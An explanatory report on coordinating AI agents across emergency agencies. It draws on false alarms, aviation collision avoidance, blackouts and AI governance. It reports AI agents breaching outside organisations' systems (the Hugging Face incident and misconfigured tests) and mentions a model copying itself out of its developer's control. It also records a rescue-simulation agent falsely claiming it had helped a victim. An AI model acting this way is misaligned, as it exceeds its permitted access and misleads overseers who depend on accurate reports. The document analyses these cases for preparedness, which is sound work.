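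On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live screens as a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memoranda for President Carter, reports that officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. In less than six minutes, participants in a second-stage call concluded that the warning was false. By then some responses had begun. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

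Afterwards the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. NORAD also moved its software testing to a separate $16 million facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. Nobody established exactly how the scenario had reached the live screens. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

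On 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Screens at the Pentagon's command centre showed nothing unusual until 12 minutes after the first false display, when 200 missiles appeared. The screens soon showed 220, all supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

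Hart and Goldwater found in interviews that the officers had three reasons to disbelieve the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The fault lay in a message that NORAD sent continuously to test its lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the error.

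Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the duty officer at the Pentagon had called the second-stage conference, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. The conference was meant partly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but its start was a trigger for takeoff. A protocol that starts an action when a meeting begins, instead of when a sensor detects something, can repeat this mistake.

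NORAD installed a software check after 3 June, but the check failed. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false numbers went out again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer, gave line tests a different format from warnings, and added a screen that showed what it was sending to others. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper (Budura, 1980), records that the bomber command also changed its rule and would no longer raise its readiness without a statement of confidence from NORAD or data directly from the sensors.

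The valley's agencies can copy two of these changes. A test message should have a format that no agent can mistake for a flood reading. Before an agent takes a costly action, it should compare the reading relayed by the water authority's computer with the reading directly from the gauge.

The people at the command posts are harder to copy. Software with fixed rules can compare a warning with the sensors, but it will notice an absurd pattern only if its designers thought of that pattern beforehand. The successful outcomes may also have depended on calm times. The National Security Archive reports the argument of the political scientist Scott Sagan that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had come during a political crisis or alongside Soviet missile tests. (The Soviet false alarm of 1983 did come at a tense time.)

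False alarms can also make people slow to believe a real one, a danger that Defense Secretary Harold Brown raised with Carter in June 1980. False alarms continued after the repairs. GAO auditors testified in 1985 that the system still reported events that had not happened, in testimony summarised in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

### Emergencies caused by AI

No gauge can measure whether an AI system has become dangerous. The best-developed substitute is the *if-then commitment*, which Holden Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the work until they are ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a *tripwire*. His main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

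The ideal test would compare how many novices succeed in making and releasing a weapon with the model and without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless substitutes or, more often, questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Testers can also miss a capability that better prompting would reveal, or overrate a model that has memorised the answers. Karnofsky proposes a *buffer*, in which safeguards start when tests suggest the tripwire is near. Like a lower flood threshold, a buffer reduces missed crises but increases false activations.

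Governments could use similar triggers. Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggests in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that states agree on "red lines" before a crisis. Crossing one would activate a prepared protocol, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. It also proposes emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, subject to strict transparency and limits set by courts. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes expert sessions on how to make such thresholds measurable and enforceable.

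The most serious objection is that the parties will dispute where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that such disputes have blocked joint action on climate change. AI developers publish substantially different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

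One developer's experience supports the objection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, though it acknowledged that its uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action. A buffer can therefore work for a company that decides alone and still fail to persuade others.

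Thresholds may also be crossed without a response. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that AI models have already done, or nearly done, things that would have justified a pause under a hypothetical commitment written in 2020. Nobody made that commitment, so no promise was broken, but the argument shows how expectations shift.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their if-then plans in advance. Each plan would state the threshold, the action, the resources, and how the organisation gets from a signal to a decision. Organisations could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The proposal draws on experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay. A registry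 would let each party see what the others intend to do, though it cannot remove that uncertainty. Companies may resist because fixed triggers limit their discretion, and a visible threshold can tempt people to act before it is reached.

Mengesha also recommends triggers based partly on effects outside the laboratory. Agencies can often agree on an effect before they agree on its cause, and Chatham House warns that attribution after a crisis seldom convinces everyone. In the valley, if two evacuation alerts went out within an hour without an officer's order, that could be enough to suspend the county's agent, whether the cause was a software fault, an intruder or the model itself.

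Another option is to prepare responses that are useful wherever the threshold lies. Mengesha and colleagues rated the capabilities governments would need across a wide range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most strategies. The result is provisional because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each.

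When several agencies share a protocol, the most useful step is to name in advance the person or body that decides whether a threshold has been crossed. The agents also need a milder action they can take while they wait for approval.

### When a language model is the trigger

The county could also use a language model to decide whether a flood has begun, based on emergency calls, photographs and social media posts. The model might detect water inside the levee that a river gauge cannot. But its judgment differs from a gauge reading in ways that affect every part of the trigger.

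The wording of the question put to the model acts as a hidden threshold. "Is the district flooding?" and "Is there any sign of flooding?" can produce different answers from the same reports. The answer can also change if callers describe the water differently. The water authority can measure a gauge's false readings over years of dry days. The county can measure the model's errors too, but the result holds only for the question, model version and kind of reports tested. The trigger therefore has to specify the exact question and model version, and it should expire when either changes.

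Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that an alarm is real, because the copies share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy is as accurate as the gauge but four-fifths of its false alarms are shared, requiring two copies to agree raises the chance that an alarm is real only from 32% to about 36%. Using different models helps less if they all read the same posts, since a hundred posts may repeat one rumour. A hoaxer can also write false posts far more easily than raise a river's water level.

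A safer design gives the model the narrower job of extracting facts from each report, such as the street and the depth of the water, while a fixed rule counts reports from separate places and checks them against a gauge. The county can also give the model the same reports in several wordings and refer the case to the duty officer if the answers differ. If the model's output is the only sign of a flood, it can justify calling that officer or starting the hospital's generators, but not sending 12,000 people onto the roads.

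## Assigning authority and making the agents work together

The triggers and classes of action specify what each agent does and when. They don't specify who may ask whom for help, which action takes priority when two conflict, or how to tell when a task is finished. Emergency services have already answered these questions for people, and a protocol can borrow many of their answers.

### Who leads, and who may task whom

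After the California wildfires of 1970, fire agencies found that they had used different terms, radio frequencies and chains of command on the same fires. They developed the Incident Command System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later built into its national standard for managing incidents. One incident commander sets the objectives. Each person takes orders from a single supervisor, who typically has about five subordinates. When command changes hands, the outgoing commander briefs the successor and announces the time of the change.

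A flood that involves several authorities calls for *unified command*. The water authority keeps control of the dam, and the county keeps control of the evacuation. Their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one action plan, and a single operations chief directs the work. The valley's agents act before the commanders have met, so the protocol has to contain the decisions the commanders would otherwise make at their first meeting.

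Mutual-aid agreements govern what agencies lend each other. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996, a US state that asks another for help must specify the service, people and equipment it needs, for how long, and where and to whom they should report. Borrowed crews keep their own leaders but work under the operational control of the state that asked. The lending state may hold back what it needs to protect itself. The compact also settles licences, liability and repayment in advance.

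At the federal level, FEMA coordinates help for responses that are, in a common saying quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". According to FEMA's *Federal Agency Mission Assignments*, other federal agencies can act under their own authority and at their own expense, or on a mission assignment from FEMA and seek repayment. The federal data catalogue's entry *Mission Assignments* defines one as a work order that directs another agency to complete a specified task and cites the funding for it.

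FEMA and its partners write some of these orders in advance. The US Forest Service's *Pre-Scripted Mission Assignments (PSMAs)*, for example, lists hand crews for emergency road clearing. FEMA (2020) defines a pre-scripted assignment as a preliminary statement of work and a cost estimate, and explicitly not as an official assignment. The agencies agree on the wording and the likely cost, but a person still decides whether to issue the order. This is a good model for actions that need approval, such as the evacuation alert. The county can write the alert and list its recipients in advance, so the duty officer only has to decide whether to send it.

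Two other FEMA rules would suit a protocol. According to FEMA's *Mission Assignment Process Overview* (2021), the assignment describes the work broadly and separate task orders give specific instructions, so details can change without reopening the whole agreement. FEMA also excludes work that already falls under the other agency's inherent authority. The valley's agencies should likewise separate their own work, such as running their pumps, from work they do at another agency's request. They need rules on payment and liability mainly for the requested work.

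### Giving a task to an agent

A fire captain who receives a request can usually recognise the caller, ask what the caller means, and object if the job is beyond her crew. Her supervisors know when her shift ends. An agent has none of these safeguards unless someone builds them in, so a task for an agent needs four additions.

| Addition | Example for the hospital network's agent | What can happen without it |
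|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | A digital signature tied to the hospital network, this agent and its model version | An impostor diverts the ambulances |
| Named responsible person | Tonight's transport supervisor, a deputy and two phone numbers | Nobody can correct the agent |
| Limit of authority | May assign up to six patient vehicles in the low district | The agent empties the whole fleet |
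| Expiry | Six hours after the trigger, unless the supervisor renews it | The agent diverts ambulances after the flood has ended |

The agent signs each message digitally with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that agent and that nobody has altered it. The four agencies must exchange public keys before the flood. A valid signature shows which agent sent a request but not whether the request is sensible, since an intruder may control that agent. The receiving agency must therefore also check the request against the sender's limit. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, software at each agency's boundary makes this check, and passes or blocks messages according to the sender's identity, the kind of interaction and the sensitivity of the data.

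The remaining difficulties arise because the agents have no common owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules and none can control the whole system. In open environments, no common authority exists. The valley belongs to the federated tier. Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote the framework for the Australian government. The paper analyses existing research and practice, and does not include a test of the controls together in a working federation.

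One of their examples shows why a limit and an expiry date are not enough. A company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only when negotiations began several days earlier, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company cannot simply cancel, because the seller has a commitment and may already have acted on it.

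In the valley, a supervisor might cut the hospital agent's allowance from six vehicles to two because the other four are needed at a bus crash. The agent has to check its authority immediately before it assigns each vehicle. If the link to the supervisor's system is down, the protocol must specify whether the last known limit still holds and for how long. Ten minutes may be reasonable for vehicles. Opening the spillway gates should require a fresh check every time, because nobody can undo it.

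Agents also pass tasks to one another, and Reid and colleagues warn that the receiving agent tends to treat the request as already authorised. If the county's agent requests vehicles from the hospital's agent, and that agent then requests them from a private ambulance company's agent, the last request should carry the original approval and a limit no larger than the first one's.

### The coordination, step by step

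The agencies first need to agree on what their words mean. A closed circuit breaker lets current flow, but a closed floodgate holds water back and a closed road carries no traffic. An agent that receives the status "riverside: closed" could conclude that the substation is live or that it is off. Similarly, the county uses "evacuate" to mean that residents should leave, while the hospital uses it to mean that staff should move patients to other beds. Reid and colleagues call this *semantic divergence*. It causes failures that trigger no error message, because each agent acts consistently on its own reading.

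A protocol can avoid these words and use "power on", "gate open 20%" and "residents leave". It should also specify units and reference points. Five metres on the river gauge may be 212 metres above sea level, and a timestamp without a time zone may be off by hours.

Standard message formats help with the next step. For public warnings, many countries use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), published by the standards consortium OASIS. A CAP message has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty, so a sender can mark a flood as extreme but only possible. Other fields give the expiry time and show whether the message is real, an exercise or a test. The field for the recommended response has different values for "Prepare" and "Evacuate". In Montecito, the county would have had to choose between them, but it would still have been using fire zones for a mudslide.

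Computer network defenders have formats for sending commands between machines. In OpenC2, also from OASIS, a command consists of an action and a target, such as "deny" and a network address, with optional start and stop times. The receiver returns a status code. A playbook in CACAO, a related standard, sets out the order of the steps, the conditions, the time limits, and what to do if a step fails. A step can be a manual task for a person, and the playbook can carry a signature and an expiry date. The valley's agencies could write their protocol in much the same form, but they would need their own list of actions for gates and ambulances.

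Fixed fields are especially useful with language-model agents because they make missing information visible. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent in free text for a trip to Sydney, and the booking agent assumes business class and the wrong departure airport. With a form, the same agent finds those two fields empty, stops and asks. But a form does not prevent misunderstanding when a word has two meanings, such as "closed" in a "status" field.

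The agents then have to divide the work. Suppose a care home in the low district has 40 residents who cannot walk, and the hospital's agent and the county's agent read the same emergency call. They may both send vehicles, or each may leave the job to the other. In the contract-net protocol, which *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) traces to 1980, a manager announces the task, collects bids from the agents and assigns the task to the best bidder. This works well while the agents can reach the manager, but the manager is a single point of failure.

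In a simpler method for the valley, agents use a shared register to claim tasks for a limited time. The hospital's agent claims the care home for 30 minutes and renews the claim as long as its vehicles are making progress. If the agent stops working, the claim lapses and the county can take over. If the register can't be reached, a default owner named in the protocol takes the task.

Some tasks will still run twice. Sending two buses to the care home wastes a bus, but carrying out the order "open the gates by another 20%" twice releases twice the intended water. The order should give the final position, "gates at 20%", so that repeating it changes nothing.

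The agencies need an order of precedence for actions that conflict. Comparing actions in pairs is more useful than relying on slogans such as "life before property", which rarely help because both sides of a serious conflict usually involve lives. Six actions form 15 pairs, few enough for the agencies to examine in a day, whereas 20 actions would form 190.

If even a partial opening of the gates would flood the river road, the main way out of the valley's low district, the gates should stay shut until the county confirms that the road is clear. If the reservoir rises high enough to endanger the dam itself, opening the gates takes priority over keeping the road dry. The water authority's engineer can then approve the opening, and the county must send people over the slower hill road. The agencies can settle these priorities calmly in advance, whereas two duty officers deciding in the middle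 of the night would each have a good argument for their own side.

Agents also need to confirm what they have done, with a measurement wherever possible. A meter that shows the generators supplying the hospital is stronger evidence than a message that they have started. The grid operator's agent can wait for that meter reading, rather than for a person, before it switches off the substation. If the reading does not arrive in time, the agent should refer the case to an officer before its 15-minute window closes.

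No exchange of messages removes all doubt, because whoever sends the last acknowledgement cannot know that it arrived. Computer scientists call this the *two generals problem*. The protocol therefore needs a default for every missing confirmation. For instance, if the county has not confirmed by 04:45 that the river road is clear, the engineer and the county's duty officer decide together by radio. That leaves 25 minutes before the window for the gates closes.

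Finally, the agencies need a joint log. This is how the flood might look in it, with a trigger at 02:10:

| Time | Agency | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Water authority | Both gauges read at least 5 metres three times; starts the pumps |
| 02:10 | Hospital network | Starts the generators |
| 02:11 | Hospital network | Announces that it will divert ambulances at 02:21 unless an officer stops it |
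| 02:12 | County | Refers the evacuation alert to the duty officer |
| 02:13 | Hospital network, water authority | Meters show generators and pumps running without the riverside substation |
| 02:14 | Grid operator | Switches off the substation |
| 02:20 | County | Officer approves; agent sends the alert, with the river road as the route |
| 02:21 | Hospital network | Diverts ambulances; no officer objected |
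| 02:22 | Hospital network | Claims the care home until 02:52 |
| 02:22 | County | Finds the care home already claimed and sends no bus |
| 02:40 | Water authority | Engineer approves the gates at 20%; agent waits for the road |
| 04:20 | County | Patrol confirms that the river road is clear |
| 04:21 | Water authority | Sets the gates at 20% |

Nobody could assemble this table afterwards without preparation. Reid and colleagues describe a *broken attribution chain*, in which each organisation has records of its own agents but nobody can link the records across organisations. They propose a shared system of identities and a log in which each organisation signs its own entries and any later changes can be detected. A signature commits the agency to its account but does not prove that the account is true. The agencies also need synchronised clocks, because a clock two minutes slow could make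 the substation appear to switch off before the generators were running.

For the language-model agents, the log should record each message and how the agent interpreted it. Investigators could then see, for example, that the hospital's agent misunderstood "closed" to mean that the power was off.

### How two aircraft agree, and what happened over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a rare example of machines from different owners that coordinate their actions within seconds. A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second to find their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until closest approach, which is 30 seconds at 5 nautical miles and 600 knots. The unit first warns the pilots of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as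 "climb" or "descend".

The two aircraft must not both climb. The unit that chooses first sends the other a message that rules out the same direction. If it has chosen to climb, the other unit must select a manoeuvre that keeps its aircraft below. When both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Each address is unique, so exactly one gives way. The negotiation can be this short because the units only have to decide which aircraft passes above the other. The agents in the valley can use the same kind of tie-break when two of them claim a task in the same second, but it cannot settle whether a road or a dam matters more.

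TCAS only advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves. The 2004 report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes how a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. The Zurich controller responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried several times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

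The Zurich controller noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The two aircraft's TCAS units had coordinated correctly. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew continued down. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died, many of them children.

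The controller did not know which advisories TCAS had issued, because his equipment did not display them. The Boeing's crew did not report their descent by radio until 23 seconds after it began, when he had turned to another aircraft. Anyone who can give a contrary order needs to see that an automatic action has started, and nobody had provided for that here.

The BFU named the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as immediate causes. It also counted the rules on TCAS among the causes, because those issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Each crew could therefore find support for what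 it did, although their actions together led to the fatal collision.

In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvre that avoided the collision. Despite this warning, international rules had not changed by the time of the Überlingen accident. In 2003 ICAO made explicit that pilots follow the resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

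The agencies in the valley should therefore decide before a crisis whether a person or a machine takes precedence, and train everyone involved to follow the same rule. Either rule, followed by both crews, would have been safer than each crew following a different one. If both had followed TCAS, its coordinated instructions would have moved the aircraft apart.

This does not mean that the machine should always prevail. TCAS had fresher data than the controller, the decision took seconds, and the two units had already coordinated with each other. But a duty engineer who can see that a gauge is broken has better information than the agent that reads it. For the substation, the protocol could let the grid operator's duty engineer overrule the agent at any time. Once the county has confirmed that the road is clear and the gates are moving, only the water authority's engineer should be able to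 stop them, and a county official who objects should call her rather than send the agent a contrary command. People should defer less to a language model than to TCAS, whose designers could test its fixed rules against very large numbers of simulated encounters.

### How well language-model agents coordinate

Experiments on simulated rescues show that agents built on language models can divide work, but unreliably. In *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, Silva and Macharet (2025) placed teams of agents in a building where each victim needed water, food or medicine. The agents knew the layout and every victim's needs, so they had nothing to search for. They messaged the whole team after each action. Silva and Macharet compared eight fairly small models with a program that followed fixed rules.

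Agents following the fixed rules saved 34 victims. Agents run by the best model saved an average of 28.5 across two randomness settings, and those run by the worst saved 20. Some agents followed each other into the same room, others ended the mission early, and one reported that it had helped a victim when it had not. The fixed program largely avoided duplicated work with a one-line rule that an agent ignores a victim if a closer agent can give all the help needed. This rule replaces negotiation, but it works only if all agents have the same information.

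All of the models, however, reached urgent victims more efficiently than the fixed program, which used urgency only to break ties. This suggests that for the care home, the language model should judge from the emergency calls who needs help first, and a fixed rule should decide which agency goes.

Organising the agents better can also help. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, ran 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 agents and eight language models. Their method separates tasks that agents can do in parallel, such as searching different areas, from tasks that must be done in order, such as finding a fire before flying crews to it. A manager agent suited to the type of work directs each group. Before a plan takes effect, the agents under a manager can object that they cannot carry out their part.

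Teams with a structure designed by a human expert scored 64% higher on average than four earlier methods, and teams with a structure generated by a language model scored 44% higher. Without a second model to criticise their designs, the language models tended to add unnecessary managers and layers. In the largest mission, the expert placed one manager over five others, close to the usual ratio in incident command. Ji and colleagues developed the method and extended the set of missions themselves, so an independent test would be valuable. All the agents also belonged to one team with one chief, unlike the valley's four agencies.

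The distinction between parallel and ordered work may explain why studies disagree about whether messages between agents help. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), agents found all 35 victims in about 730 steps. Without messages they needed about 718, a difference well within normal variation, but without memory they needed 1,062. Searching is parallel work, and an agent that remembers where it has been needs little advice. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups shared a stock of apples and trees that could run out, and the experimenters introduced disruptions. Messages clearly helped the language-model agents, though human groups coped better than the agents with or without messages. Much of the flood protocol is ordered work, so losing communication would hurt it more than it hurt the search.

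The agencies will probably also buy different models. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested 13 models in a survival game in which some tasks require several agents to act together or hand work over in time. On the hardest setting, the models earned an average of 6.2% of the possible reward. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% of the reward for coordination, so an agency cannot assume that an agent good at its own job will work well with others. In initial experiments, teams that combined different models made more progress on ordinary tasks than teams of one model, but coordinated less well.

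Written rules made a large difference in the same study. One model, Gemma-4-31B, earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when it knew only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when it also received the coordination rules and cues about particular targets. Newer models may score higher, and a game is very different from a flood. Still, these results favour writing the order of precedence and the claiming rule into the protocol and enforcing them in ordinary software, rather than leaving the agents to work them out in conversation.

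### When an AI company's agents reach someone else's systems

AI companies have written detailed rules for their own conduct, but these rules say little about joint action with others. Mengesha finds that the companies' if-then policies treat each hazard separately and concentrate on prevention. The policies include no explicit response for cases that span hazard categories, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself further. Companies, governments and infrastructure operators might therefore not discuss their responses until a crisis has begun.

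The gap exists because a company that prepares for a joint response bears the expense, while everyone shares the benefit. Other fields have overcome similar incentives with standing arrangements. US infrastructure sectors have lead agencies that bring owners and operators together. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common scale for nuclear incidents, so that nobody has to debate what "serious" means during an accident. Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents have less distinct categories and that these older arrangements developed over decades.

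The question became practical in 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that attackers had entered its systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

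It is unclear from these dates what the companies told each other privately. According to Fortune, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on 26 August about the Hugging Face attack. The public record includes this disclosure and investigation after the attack, but no procedure agreed beforehand that would have let the victim identify the agents' owner and have the agents stopped.

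Such a procedure could be simple. Each company could keep a staffed contact point, give its agents identities that outsiders can look up, and promise to suspend an agent within a fixed time when another organisation reports it with evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree on a joint response to data leaks and report incidents to each other. Their proposals assume that the organisations have joined a common framework, but a stray agent may reach an organisation outside it. A contact point open to anyone would cover that case, though the company would have to sort real reports from mistaken and malicious ones. The valley's agencies should also publish such a contact number, because the first person to notice that an agent has gone wrong may work for the next town downstream.

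## How automated actions spread from one agency to the next

Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. When the grid operator's agent switches off a substation, it changes the conditions that other agencies' agents measure, and one of those changes may trigger another agent's protocol. A *cascade* is a chain in which one automated action or failure causes others. Cascades spread by four mechanisms, and each leaves different traces in the agencies' records.

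| Mechanism | Example in the valley | Traces in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A protective action shifts load onto a neighbour | One hospital diverts its ambulances, so the next hospital fills up and diverts its own | Neighbours fail in sequence, each soon after its load rose |
| An agent acts on stale or conflicting data | The county's agent sends residents along a road that closed an hour ago | The action suited an earlier moment, or another copy of the data |
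| Many agents respond alike to one signal | Five ambulance services choose the same hospital because it lists the most free beds | Actions start almost together, with no message between them |
| An error passes from agent to agent as trusted input | One agent misreads an emergency call, and the others act on its report | Several confident reports lead back to one source |

The agencies need to tell these mechanisms apart because the remedies differ. Spare beds at the next hospital absorb a shifted load, but they do nothing about an outdated map. Large failures usually involve more than one mechanism. (Retaliation between adversaries is a separate problem, which the valley's agencies do not have.)

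### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose that each automated action causes *k* others on average. The first action causes k more, those cause k² more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first action, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

This gives 2 actions at k = 0.5, 5 at k = 0.8 and 20 at k = 0.95. Because the total climbs steeply as k approaches 1, one more automatic response may add far more actions in a tightly connected protocol than in a loosely connected one. At k = 1 or above, the expected total is infinite.

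Cascades that average five actions can vary widely in length. If the number of further actions each action triggers follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 0.8, 45% of cascades stop after the first action and about 11% run to more than ten. So agencies that have used such a protocol three or four times without trouble have learned little about its worst cases.

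Some cascades return to where they began. The *loop gain* is the size of the change that comes back for each unit of change that entered the loop. Suppose the pumps in the flood protocol depended on several small substations in the low district, instead of the riverside substation as in the first draft. Rising water makes the grid operator's agent switch off a substation, the pumps it feeds stop, and the water rises further. If each 10 cm rise causes shutdowns that add 6 cm, the loop gain is 0.6. An initial rise of 10 cm leads to a further 6 cm, then 3.6 cm, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 cm.

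| Loop gain | Total rise after 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Final rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 cm | 23 cm | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| 0.95 | 19.5 cm | 45 cm | 80 cm | 200 cm |
| 1.1 | 21 cm | 61 cm | 159 cm | Does not settle |

After two steps, an officer watching the water could hardly tell a gain of 0.95, at which each response is smaller than the last, from a gain of 1.1, at which each is larger. She could still find out in time to intervene if each round took ten minutes, but not if it took ten seconds.

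The gain of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. A loop might have a gain of 0.6 because a 10 cm rise stops three pumps and each stopped pump adds 2 cm. If the water authority gives two of those pumps their own generators, the gain falls to 0.2 and the final rise to 12.5 cm. The agencies can therefore weaken whichever link is cheapest to change.

Both formulas assume that k or the loop gain stays constant, that actions have their effects independently, that there is always more equipment to switch off, and that nobody intervenes. None of these assumptions holds exactly. The gain jumps if the water reaches several substations at the same height, and shared causes make very large cascades more common. But every real cascade ends when nothing is left to switch off, and a person who prevents half of the further actions halves k, which at k = 0.95 reduces the expected total from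 20 actions to about 2. The formulas are more useful for comparing two drafts of a protocol than for predicting the effects of a flood.

### North America, August 2003: load moves to the neighbours

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some areas had no power for four days, and estimated US costs range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

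Electricity takes every available path, so when one transmission line disconnects, the others pick up its load almost at once. A protective relay follows a fixed rule to disconnect a line when the relay's measurements resemble a short circuit. This protects the line and anyone near it, but the rule does not depend on how much more load the neighbouring lines can carry.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio failed after touching trees. Their load moved to other lines, including lower-voltage ones that soon began to fail as well. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis-Star, because the current was so high and the voltage so low that its measurements resembled those of a distant short circuit. There was no short circuit on the line, but the relay worked exactly as engineers had set it.

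More lines in Ohio disconnected three minutes later. Lines in Michigan followed at 16:10:36, and by 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, as Layton recounts in an engineering course based on the official report.

People had an hour to act before the Sammis-Star line disconnected and almost no time afterwards. The task force found that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron during that hour might have prevented the cascade. That was a small share of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. But the local utility's alarm software had failed at 14:14, and its operators did not realise how much of their system was in trouble or that they still had time to act. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of North America's grid reliability council,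 attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act that people could have prevented.

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single component, but a second loss can come before they have adjusted to the first. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire took a 400 kV line out of service. A couple of minutes later, generation fell unexpectedly in one part of the grid, which overloaded other lines, according to *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

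This evidence also applies to language-model agents when they divert a real load. Diverted patients, like diverted current, have to go somewhere else, whatever kind of software diverted them. Patients take minutes to arrive, while current takes fractions of a second, so there is more time for review. Before the hospital network's agent diverts an ambulance, it should confirm that the receiving hospital has room. If every nearby hospital is close to full, it should refer the case to an officer.

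### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a protocol raises the voltage

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. It was the first European blackout in which excessive voltage drove the cascade.

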